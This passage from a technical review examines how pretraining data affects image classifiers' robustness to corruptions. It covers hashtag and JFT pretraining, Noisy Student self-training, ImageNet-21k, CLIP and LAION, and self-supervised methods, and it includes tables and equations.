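in percent. Ten times as many parameters therefore lower the failure rate by 12.5 points, and ten times as many images lower it by only 0.5. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data alone, the effect was 3.2 points, but larger networks tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59), so that figure includes some of the benefit of size.

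The fit compares different families, so the coefficient for size also reflects differences in recipe and training method. The fit gives a failure rate of about 20% for DINOv2's ViT-g, while the measured rate is 10.3%. The parameter counts are also inconsistent. The study lists 428 million for a CLIP ViT-L/14, but Wang and colleagues list 304 million for the image network, so the larger figure probably includes the separate network that processes the captions.

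A more basic problem is that the equation adds the effects of parameters and images, so ten times the parameters must help equally with one million images and with one billion. This does not hold for Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ViTs, for which going from 86 to 307 million parameters hurt with ImageNet-1k and helped most with JFT-300M. An equation in which the benefit of size grows with the number of images would fit those results better. The small coefficient for data is therefore poor evidence that more images matter little for a large network.

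## Pretraining on labelled, hashtagged and pseudo-labelled images

Large networks gain most from extra pretraining images, but labelling hundreds of millions of images by hand is too expensive, and cheaper methods often produce wrong labels. The datasets used for the results above differ in how many of their labels people assigned or checked.

### Where the labels come from

ImageNet-21k is the most carefully labelled of these datasets. Its images came from web searches for about 21,000 categories, and paid workers checked the results. Google labelled JFT-300M automatically, using signals from the web, without checking each image by hand.

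*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) trained ResNeXt networks to predict the hashtags that Instagram users had given nearly a billion of their own images. ResNeXt is a ResNet that splits the convolution in each block into parallel groups. The paper tried vocabularies of 1,500 to 17,000 hashtags, and the smallest, which was matched to the ImageNet classes, worked best on ordinary ImageNet. After fine-tuning, one network reached 84.2% clean accuracy, 4.6 points more than the same architecture trained without Instagram images. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) places hashtags between human labels and no labels, because they are noisy but easy to collect in large numbers.

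Pseudo-labels need no people at all. A trained network classifies unlabelled images, and another network learns from its answers.

### Why more varied images might help

A network only has to learn cues that work on its training images. If fur texture is enough to tell wolves from huskies in a small dataset, the network can rely on texture alone, and pixel noise then destroys the only cue it uses. A much larger dataset will include distant wolves and wolves at dusk, which can be recognised by body shape but not by texture. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) argues more generally that more data constrain a network's behaviour more strongly.

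The other explanation is that web images may already include the test corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to networks trained on large web datasets. Only the first explanation predicts a gain on corruptions that are missing from the pretraining images.

### More images or longer training

Networks pretrained on more images are usually trained for longer too. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the number of images and the training length separately. They pretrained a ResNet-50 and the much larger ResNet-101x3 on five subsets of ImageNet-21k, from 1.28 to 13 million images, with five training lengths for each subset, from 113,000 to 1.1 million steps of 1,024 images. They repeated this with subsets of JFT, then fine-tuned every network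 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-C and on several sets of new photographs and video frames.

With 13 million images and 1.12 million steps, the ResNet-101x3 made 20% to 30% fewer errors on the shifted test sets than with about one million images and 112,000 steps. The gains were smallest on one of the video sets. Each run went through its images about 90 times. Longer training without more images did not have the same effect. On every subset smaller than the full ImageNet-21k, accuracy was lower after 1.12 million steps than after 457,000, probably because the network overfitted, but on JFT subsets the longer training often still helped.

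The larger network made 5% to 20% fewer errors than ResNet-50, and its advantage generally grew with the number of images, the same pattern that Bhojanapalli and colleagues found.

Djolonga and colleagues conclude that scale improves robustness disproportionately and clean accuracy only marginally. This is true in percentage points, but the trend line from Taori and colleagues predicts it. If clean error falls from 20% to 15%, the line predicts that corruption error will fall from about 47% to 36%, and both are cuts of about a quarter. A 20% to 30% cut in corruption error therefore shows extra robustness only if clean error falls by a smaller fraction.

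Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that a ResNet-101x3 had 21% lower clean error and 21% lower corruption error when pretrained on ImageNet-21k rather than ImageNet-1k. This suggests that the larger dataset did not improve corruption robustness beyond the gain in clean accuracy.

Djolonga and colleagues also examined 39 existing networks from 12 groups and tested how much 23 robustness scores help identify a network's group once its clean accuracy is known. Scores based on ImageNet pictures, such as ImageNet-C, added very little, and those based on new photographs or video added slightly more.

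To find out what networks learn from larger datasets, the team pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied their position, size and rotation. Accuracy varied less across positions, sizes and angles in networks pretrained on more images, and the effect was stronger in the larger network. This supports the idea that variety in the training data makes a network less dependent on how an object appears, though the test varied geometry and did not include noise or blur.

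### ResNeXt networks trained on hashtags

Orhan tested the hashtag-pretrained networks Facebook released and an ordinary ResNeXt-101. The model names in the table give the number of parallel groups and their width. The effective robustness figures are estimates because they use corruption accuracies calculated from mCE.

| ResNeXt-101 version | Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | rCE | Effective robustness (points) |
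|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×8 | none (ImageNet only) | 79.3 | 66.6 | 91.1 | −4 |
| 32×8 | hashtags | 82.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 | +2 |
| 32×16 | hashtags | 84.2 | 48.8 | 65.0 | −1 |
| 32×32 | hashtags | 85.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | −2 |
| 32×48 | hashtags | 85.4 | 45.7 | 61.8 | −2 |

The first two networks have the same architecture, and hashtag pretraining lowered mCE by 14.9. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 12 points, compared with the 6 or 7 points expected from the gain in clean accuracy. Orhan attributes the whole difference to the training images. However, Facebook also trained the hashtag networks on images with altered brightness and contrast, which are ImageNet-C corruptions, and may not have done so for the ordinary network.

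The ordinary network is also a weak baseline. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet-1k has 82.2% clean accuracy and an mCE of 52.9. The smallest hashtag network has the same clean accuracy and an mCE of 51.7. The benchmark's ResNeXt-101 may differ in size and probably used a newer training recipe, so a better recipe or a somewhat larger network can apparently provide most of the improvement that nearly a billion hashtagged images gave at this size.

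Widening the network pretrained on hashtagged images from 8 to 48 raised its corruption accuracy by about 5 points, less than the 8 points predicted from its clean accuracy. The largest network, with 829 million parameters, held the ImageNet-C record in 2019 but was still slightly below the trend line relating corruption accuracy to clean accuracy.

Orhan also measured how often the networks choose an object's shape over its texture when the two conflict. Pretraining on a billion hashtagged images raised the share of shape choices from 25.9% to 39.1% for the 32×8 network, and none of the wider networks exceeded 42.8%. People choose the shape 95.9% of the time.

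### Noisy Student

Google researchers used JFT in a different way, ignoring its labels. Their method, which Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) describe in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, has five steps:

1. Train a teacher, an EfficientNet-B7, on the labelled ImageNet images.
2. Select the unlabelled images. A small network guesses the class of each of the 300 million JFT pictures. The researchers keep guesses with a confidence above 0.3, take at most 130,000 pictures per class, and duplicate pictures in classes that have fewer. This gives 130 million images, of which 81 million are different.
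3. Let the teacher label these images. It sees undistorted pictures, and its pseudo-labels are probabilities for all the classes, not single answers.
4. Train a larger student, EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million parameters, on both sets of images together, with noise. The noise consists of RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random.
5. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 3.

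With $n$ labelled images $x_i$ and $m$ unlabelled images $\tilde{x}_i$, the student's weights $\theta$ minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f_{\mathrm{noised}}(x_i,\theta)\big)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(\tilde{y}_i,f_{\mathrm{noised}}(\tilde{x}_i,\theta)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $y_i$ a human label and $\tilde{y}_i$ a pseudo-label. Without noise, a student with the teacher's architecture could copy the teacher exactly and would have nothing left to learn from the unlabelled images. With noise, it has to give a distorted picture the label that the teacher gave the clean one, which is close to what ImageNet-C tests. Three rounds raised clean accuracy to 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%. Training the largest network took six days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips.

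The resulting mCE was 28.3, compared with a previous best of 45.7 for the largest ResNeXt pretrained on hashtagged images, but the two figures were measured on ImageNet-C images of different sizes.

| Network | Image size (pixels) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest hashtag ResNeXt-101 | 224 | not reported | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet only | 224 | 62.6 | 47.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 224 | 76.5 | 30.0 |
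| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet only | 299 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 299 | 77.8 | 28.3 |

At 224 pixels, Noisy Student's mCE lead over the ResNeXt shrinks only from 17.4 to 15.7 points, so image size explains little of the gap. Network size alone doesn't explain it either, because without the extra images EfficientNet-L2 has a slightly worse mCE than the hashtag ResNeXt at the same image size and is only half a point more accurate on clean images than EfficientNet-B7. Self-training lowered L2's mCE by 17.5 points at 224 pixels and by 14.2 at 299.

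Some of that gain follows from clean accuracy, which rose from 85.5% to 88.4%. The trend line predicts a gain of about 8 points in corruption accuracy for that rise, and the actual gain was 11 to 14 points. The comparison is approximate because Xie and colleagues ran the corruption tests without the final higher-resolution fine-tuning they used for the clean result.

Separating the images from the augmentation is harder. The researchers removed the noise in stages from an EfficientNet-B5's training on the unlabelled images.

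| EfficientNet-B5 training | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 84.0 |
| + 130 million pseudo-labelled images, no noise on them | 84.3 |
| + dropout and stochastic depth on them | 84.6 |
| + RandAugment on them | 85.1 |

The extra images without noise added 0.3 points of clean accuracy, and the noise added another 0.8, so most of the benefit came from using the two together. These versions have no ImageNet-C scores, but augmentation probably matters more on that benchmark, since RandAugment raised EfficientNet-B7's corruption accuracy far more than its clean accuracy in Taori and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that RandAugment overlaps slightly with ImageNet-C.

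In the same tests by Taori and colleagues, EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment had 69.1% corruption accuracy, higher than the 66.6% of the much larger EfficientNet-L2 without extra images. If the two teams prepared the corrupted images in the same way, L2 was a weak baseline and the gain from self-training is smaller than it appears in the table.

Pseudo-labels do not make every network robust. The "semi-weakly supervised" ResNet-50 also learned from a teacher's labels on Instagram images, but it fell below the trend line in Benz and colleagues' comparison. According to Xie and colleagues, the method trained the student on pseudo-labelled images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet, and did not rely on heavy noise. The network was also small, with 26 million parameters.

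JFT's own labels seem to work about as well as the teacher's pseudo-labels. Google's ViT-H/14, pretrained on JFT's labels, scores within a point of Noisy Student on both clean and corrupted images, though the ViT's corruption average covers four more corruption types.

### Networks fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k

ImageNet-21k is small by comparison, but researchers can download it, and many public networks are pretrained on it. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests several of these networks on ImageNet-C and two newer datasets. One contains ten corruption types that look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. The other, ImageNet-3DCC, uses scene depth to make effects such as fog and defocus more realistic.

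| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ten other types | mCE, ImageNet-3DCC | Effective robustness on ImageNet-C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S | 50 | 83.1 | 50.5 | 44.5 | 52.8 | +1 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 84.7 | 44.7 | 38.3 | 47.4 | +1 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 85.8 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 43.1 | +1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 | −3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 86.3 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 46.4 | −5 |
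| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 78.0 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 66.3 | +3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 45.3 | +6 |

Swin improves with size on all three sets and stays just above the trend line. ConvNeXt's lack of improvement with size is partly specific to ImageNet-C, because its mCE falls by 2.7 on the ten other corruption types and by 2.5 on ImageNet-3DCC. ViT-L/16 has the best mCE and the highest effective robustness in the table on ImageNet-C, but on the ten other types its mCE is 7.4 higher than Swin-L's.

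Every network in the table used ImageNet-21k, so the table does not show how much the dataset contributes. Comparing it with scores for the same architectures trained without extra images gives a rough estimate. Du and colleagues measured these scores for Swin, and Yang and colleagues measured them for ConvNeXt.

| Network | Clean accuracy without → with ImageNet-21k (%) | Corruption accuracy without → with ImageNet-21k (%) | Gain predicted from clean accuracy (points) |
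|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S | 83.2 → 83.1 | 59.0 → 60.4 | 0 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 → 84.7 | 59.8 → 65.0 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.0 → 85.5 | 58 (estimated) → 63.2 | 4 |

Using ten times as many images raised corruption accuracy by 1 to 5 points, but only one or two points of that gain exceed the prediction. Differences between the teams' test pipelines could produce a gap of one or two points.

Better design and training can substitute for this much data. MViTv2-L, trained only on ImageNet-1k, has an mCE of 41.9, almost the same as Swin-L's 41.7, and the two models have a similar number of parameters.

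Fine-tuning and input size can matter even more than the pretraining dataset. The ViT-B/16 that Wang and colleagues tested classifies 51.4% of corrupted images correctly, 14 percentage points less than Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ViT-B/16, which was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k but took larger images.

### Supervised networks in the 2025 comparison

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared average failure rates by training method. The rate was 34.3% for supervised networks, 28.4% for networks pretrained without labels and 27.9% for networks pretrained on images with captions. The supervised group includes small networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, such as ResNet-50, while all the networks pretrained with captions learned from at least 400 million images, so the comparison does not show that labels make networks less robust.

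The best supervised result highlighted in the study is 16.8%, from SwinV2-L, an updated Swin with 198 million parameters that was trained on 14 million images. The study's equation, based on the numbers of parameters and images, gives about 30% for such a network, so SwinV2-L's design, training recipe or input size must account for much of the difference.

They also report a similar failure rate for the older Swin-L, which they list as trained only on ImageNet-1k, and suggest that architecture and training can make up for a small dataset. But the public Swin-L networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the listed dataset is probably wrong. MViTv2-L is better evidence for the same claim.

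## Pretraining on image-text pairs

Many images on the web come with text, which can replace class labels. OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, 2021) learns to match images with their captions and needs no fixed list of classes. CLIP networks keep more of their accuracy on photographs from new sources than ordinary classifiers do, but their advantage on ImageNet-C is much less clear.

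### From captions to a classifier

CLIP trains two networks together. As *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes, an image encoder $g$ turns a picture $x$ into a vector, and a text encoder $h$ turns a caption $s$ into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of pairs and raises the similarity of each picture to its own caption relative to the other captions. The loss for picture $i$ is

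$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\langle g(x_i),h(s_i)\rangle/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\langle g(x_i),h(s_j)\rangle/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates similar scores. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.4, the fraction becomes 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

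To classify ImageNet images, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and encodes all 1,000 captions. The predicted class is the one whose caption vector is most similar to the image's vector $g(x)$. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled ImageNet images. The caption vectors form a matrix $W$ and the output is $g(x)^\top W$, so a zero-shot classifier is a linear layer whose weights come from the text encoder. A linear probe learns $W$ from labelled images instead, and fine-tuning changes $g$ as well.

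### LAION-2B and OpenAI's 400 million images

Wang and colleagues tested ViTs pretrained on LAION-2B and on OpenAI's 400 million pairs, all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Some were first fine-tuned on ImageNet-12k, a subset of the full ImageNet with about 12,000 classes. Each cell below gives the score without and with the ImageNet-12k stage. The last column again uses the trend line from Taori and colleagues.

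| Network | Captioned images | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 85.2 → 85.8 | 60.3 → 63.7 | 50.3 → 46.0 | −5 → −3 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million | 85.1 → 85.6 | 60.0 → 63.1 | 50.7 → 46.8 | −5 → −3 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 86.3 → 86.8 | 61.9 → 68.5 | 48.3 → 40.0 | −6 → −1 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 87.6 → 88.0 | 69.9 → 72.4 | 38.7 → 35.2 | −1 → 0 |
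| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 87.2 → 88.0 | 68.6 → 71.8 | 39.8 → 35.8 | −2 → 0 |

None of these networks is above the trend line. The ViT-L/16 in the same benchmark, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, has only 84.4% clean accuracy, yet its mCE of 39.7 is almost as good as that of OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more pretraining images do not necessarily make a network more robust, but their evidence comes from one network size. The two datasets tie at ViT-B/16, but at ViT-L/14 the network pretrained on the larger dataset has an mCE 9.7 points worse. Its corruption accuracy is eight points lower, and its lower clean accuracy explains three or four of those points. The ImageNet-12k stage halves the gap in mCE, and clean accuracy then explains most of the rest. The fine-tuning recipe may have suited LAION's ViT-L/14 badly, or OpenAI's images or captions may be better.

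Zero-shot results favour the second explanation, since they involve no fine-tuning. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares pretraining datasets at a fixed architecture. In the next table, the corruption column shows average accuracy on six ImageNet-3DCC corruptions at severity 5, and the other column shows average accuracy on seven uncorrupted test sets, including ImageNet. The OpenAI row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

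| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 uncorrupted (%) | ViT-B/16 corrupted (%) | ViT-L/14 uncorrupted (%) | ViT-L/14 corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 61 | 32 | 68 | 38 |
| LAION-2B | 64 | 34 | 72 | 42 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 67 | 35 | 76 | 45 |
| DFN-2B | 70 | 40 | 78 | 50 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | 59 | 34 | 72 | 46 |

MetaCLIP balances raw web images using metadata, and DFN selects them with a network trained on high-quality data. Selecting images in these ways raised accuracy on corrupted images by three to eight points at the same dataset size, while going from 400 million to two billion LAION images raised it by two to four. So 400 million well-chosen pairs gave better results than two billion LAION pairs. Selection also made the networks better classifiers in general, raising accuracy on the uncorrupted sets by six to eight points.

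OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the same average on uncorrupted images as LAION-2B's and is four points better on corrupted ones. The two tie on corruptions at ViT-B/16 and after fine-tuning. Better-chosen images are therefore the most likely reason for the lead of OpenAI's smaller dataset. Outsiders cannot check this, because *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that OpenAI has not released its training data.

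### Data source and encoder across 84 CLIP networks

The main part of Tu and colleagues' study covers 84 zero-shot CLIP networks, 44 fine-tuned ones and 127 ImageNet networks trained without captions. It uses ImageNet-X, which labels how each ImageNet validation picture differs from a typical one, for example in pose, background or colour. The researchers analysed ten of these factors, which are natural variations in clean photographs, so the results don't directly measure robustness to noise or blur.

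For each factor, Tu and colleagues plotted a network's accuracy on the affected pictures against its overall accuracy. At the same overall accuracy, CLIP networks did better than the others on six factors, including texture, colour, and objects that appear unusually large or small. They did worse on pose and on partly visible objects, and about equally well on background.

The data source mattered more than the amount of data. CLIP networks trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images followed one trend line, while those trained on OpenAI's images followed another. The LAION networks did better on unusual shapes, and the OpenAI networks did better on pose and background. Adding images from the same source apparently improves a classifier along the same line, while changing the source can shift the line.

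Tu and colleagues compared encoders on the six 3D corruptions, using only networks trained on LAION. They found a steeper trend for convolutional encoders than for ViTs and concluded that convolutional encoders are more robust, but ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B/16 by only one point when both are trained on LAION-2B.

### Variance collapse

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) studies how corruptions affect image vectors. It reports that OpenAI's ViT-L/14, without fine-tuning, classifies only 39.6% of ImageNet-C images correctly at severity 5. Accuracy is 25% on glass blur and between 27% and 30% on the three kinds of noise. *BATCLIP* (2024) also reports a notable drop in accuracy on corrupted images for several CLIP encoders.

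Good image vectors should be close together within a class and far apart between classes. On CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, Bao and colleagues found that the spread within classes and the spread between classes both shrank as severity increased, so the vectors of all the images became more alike. They call this variance collapse. Across the clean images and 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the spread between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

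Their explanation treats an image vector as a mixture with a fixed total length. Let $m$ be the strength of the features that identify the class, $r$ that of unrelated features such as the background, $d$ that of a shift that the corruption adds to every picture alike, and $n$ that of random noise. At severity $s$, with two classes, the spreads are

$$V_{\mathrm{between}}=\frac{m}{m+r+s^2(d+n)},\qquad V_{\mathrm{within}}=\frac{r+s^2n}{m+r+s^2(d+n)}$$

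With $m=r=4$, $d=6$ and $n=2$, both spreads are 0.5 without corruption. They fall to 0.25 and 0.38 at $s=1$, and to 0.1 and 0.3 at $s=2$. The encoder represents the corruption, such as fog, as well as the object. As $s$ grows, the shared shift takes up more of the vector, and the class features get a smaller share.

The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since any two quantities that get worse with severity will correlate. A better test is to undo the collapse, which Bao and colleagues did with a method called Mint. It adjusts the encoder's layer normalization weights during testing so that the classes it predicts move apart. Mint raised accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 39.6% to 47.0%, or to 45.8% when the images arrived one at a time. It also moves each caption vector towards the average image vector of its class, so the gain is not due to the spread alone. They tested only CLIP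 encoders, and ordinary classifiers may collapse in the same way.

*Uniformity First* (2025) tested captions that mention the corruption, such as "a blurry photo of a goldfish", with a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION and found that they could not make up for the lost accuracy. It concludes that CLIP represents image quality poorly. This conclusion need not contradict Bao and colleagues, because a corruption can move the image vectors a long way in a direction that no caption describes.

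### Corruptions chosen for a domain

ImageNet-C applies the same 15 corruptions to every image, but a factory camera and an ultrasound scanner corrupt images in different ways. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o to choose corruptions for each of six domains, given a description of the domain and a list of possible corruptions. They repeated each request ten times and kept the majority choice. GPT-4o consistently chose brightness, contrast and rotation across domains, and added clouds for satellite images.

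Koddenbrock and colleagues mainly measured the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes after the corruption. Computing it requires no labels, but a network that always gave the same wrong answer would have a flip rate of zero, so they also computed error-based scores where they had labels.

CLIP was the most robust overall of three caption-trained models. SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a sigmoid one, did better than CLIP in some domains. ALIGN was the weakest, although Google trained it on more than a billion pairs, over twice as many as CLIP was trained on. Among the CLIP variants, larger networks were more robust, while the effects of smaller patches and higher input resolution varied by domain. Patch size also had mixed effects on ImageNet-C.

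Koddenbrock and colleagues also credit QuickGELU, a version of the GELU activation function that takes less compute, because the best network was a ViT-L/14 that uses it. OpenAI's networks use QuickGELU and many LAION networks use ordinary GELU, so the training data may partly explain this result.

### Natural shifts and the exposure objection

CLIP's reputation for robustness rests on natural shifts, which are test photographs and drawings from sources other than ImageNet. OpenAI compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP lost far less accuracy as the test sets moved away from ImageNet. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* reports that zero-shot networks lie on a higher trend line when accuracy under shift is plotted against ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the composition of the training data, and Tu and colleagues'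 finding that CLIP models trained on LAION and on OpenAI's data fall on separate lines supports this. The zero-shot networks on the higher line also include a ViT pretrained on JFT, which has no captions, so language does not seem to be essential.

The advantage may not extend to other shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that every CLIP network had positive effective robustness on natural shifts, but CLIP generally did not improve on the corresponding standard networks in the paper's other tests.

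For corruptions there is also the exposure objection, that web-trained networks may have practised on blurry and compressed pictures. Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence for it:

- Searching LAION for the names of the corruptions easily turned up similar pictures.
- A standard measure of the distance between image collections gave about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, their set of six artificial distortions such as mosaics, stickers and bent vertical lines.
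- Recent networks reach similar, high scores on ImageNet-C but differ widely on LAION-C.

The last point is the weakest. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B could only guess, so LAION-C would be hard even if its distortions were familiar. The second point shows that the distortions are unusual, but not how much a network gains from having seen ordinary distortions. Li and colleagues did not count the corrupted pictures in LAION or retrain a network without them.

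Training on corrupted images can greatly improve a model's accuracy on those corruptions. Fine-tuning a LAION-pretrained ViT-H on 336,000 images with the same distortions used in LAION-C raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45% to 81% and on stickers from 25% to 67%. The proportion of corrupted images in web data is unknown but probably much smaller.

If practice were the whole explanation, caption-trained networks should lose their lead on LAION-C.

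| Network | Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none (ImageNet only) | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 88.6 | 57.3 |

At base size, the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k beats both networks pretrained on LAION, as the objection predicts. The large caption-trained networks do much better, and their average is higher than the best human observer's 55.2%. But Li and colleagues list no large ViT trained on ImageNet-21k to compare them with, so the networks' lead may come from size.

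Other results count against the objection. Across 40 networks, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C have a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of networks have the same order on both. Robustness on ImageNet-C therefore carries over to distortions that are rare on the web. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 leads the ViT-L/16 from ImageNet-21k by 1.1 points of mCE on ImageNet-C and by 6.7 on ten corruption types chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. If exposure to common corruptions during pretraining explained the lead, it should be larger on ImageNet-C. However, this is only one pair of networks, and OpenAI's also has better clean accuracy.

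Exposure probably raises the scores of web-trained networks somewhat, but the fine-tuned CLIP networks above have no extra robustness on ImageNet-C for it to explain.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its ImageNet classification but also makes it more like an ordinary classifier. Tu and colleagues measured how often CLIP recognises an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share fell from 57.5% to 40.1% for a ViT-B/32 and from 47.3% to 34.5% for a ViT-B/16. After fine-tuning on the same images with CLIP's own contrastive loss, the shares were 56.1% and 44.8%. The drop in shape preference therefore comes mainly from the training objective. Fine-tuned networks also did worse than zero-shot ones on unusual textures and large objects, but better on unusual patterns and partly visible objects.

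One remedy is WiSE-FT, the method that *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* proposes. It averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

WiSE-FT gives the original CLIP network at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned one at $\alpha=1$. The aim is to keep the fine-tuned network's better ImageNet accuracy without losing the original's robustness to natural shifts. In Tu and colleagues' tests, WiSE-FT was slightly less robust than zero-shot CLIP on large objects. Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network preserved robustness on several factors.

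These tests used clean photographs, and Tu and colleagues did not measure either method on corruptions, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust to noise or blur, and whether averaging restores that robustness. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned networks are at or below the trend line, which is consistent with such a loss, but their benchmark has no zero-shot scores for comparison. The ImageNet-12k stage raised effective robustness by about one to five points, so further supervised training does not always reduce it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the broader range of classes helps preserve what the network learned in pretraining. They were discussing the detection of unfamiliar objects, but the same may be true of corruptions.

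## Self-supervised pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining teaches a network from images alone, without labels or captions. The training task comes from the image itself, such as predicting a hidden part. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on its usual labels and, at the same time, on a simple self-supervised task, recognising how far an image had been rotated. The extra task made the classifier more accurate on corrupted images. Later researchers left labels out of pretraining altogether and used far more images.

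### Three training tasks without labels

One approach trains the network to match two views of the same image. Each view is a random variant, usually made by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours and brightness. The network turns each view into a vector, and the loss falls as the two vectors from one image become more similar to each other relative to the vectors from other images in the batch. This is CLIP's loss with a second view in place of the caption. Without the other images, the network could match all the views perfectly by giving every image the same vector.

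View matching trains the network to ignore whatever the random changes alter. If one view of a dog is sharp and the other blurred, the texture of the fur appears in only one, so the network has to rely on features such as the outline. Blur, brightness and contrast are also ImageNet-C corruptions, so view matching trains the network on some of the test corruptions, much as RandAugment does.

Masked image modelling trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image's patches at random and passes only the visible ones through a ViT. A small second network then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches, and the loss is the squared difference from the real pixels. This makes the ViT less sensitive to missing parts of an image. It does not teach the ViT to ignore colour or brightness, because both are needed to predict the hidden pixels correctly.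 BEiTv2 predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels, so it doesn't need to reproduce every detail.

Self-distillation, the method behind DINO, uses two copies of one architecture, a student and a teacher:

1. The training program takes several crops of an image, some large and some small. DINOv3 uses two crops of 256×256 pixels and eight of 112×112.
2. Student and teacher each score their crops against a long list of "prototypes", which are categories without names that form during training. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
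3. The student learns to give the probabilities that the teacher gave for a different crop of the same image.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.

With teacher probabilities $p_t$, student probabilities $p_s$ and weights $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$, the loss and the teacher's update are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DINO}}=-\sum_k p_{t,k}\log p_{s,k},\qquad \theta_t\leftarrow m\,\theta_t+(1-m)\,\theta_s$$

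If the teacher assigns three prototypes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.89, compared with a minimum of 0.80 when the student matches the teacher exactly. In DINOv2, the teacher's momentum $m$ starts at 0.994 and rises to 1. At 0.994, each step moves the teacher's weights 0.6% of the way toward the student's, so the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last 170 steps. A separate step balances the teacher's probabilities across the prototypes, because the two networks could otherwise agree by assigning every image to the same prototype.

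Self-distillation trains the network to recognise a subject from any part of the picture. It also blurs its crops and changes their colours, so its training overlaps with ImageNet-C in the same way as view matching does.

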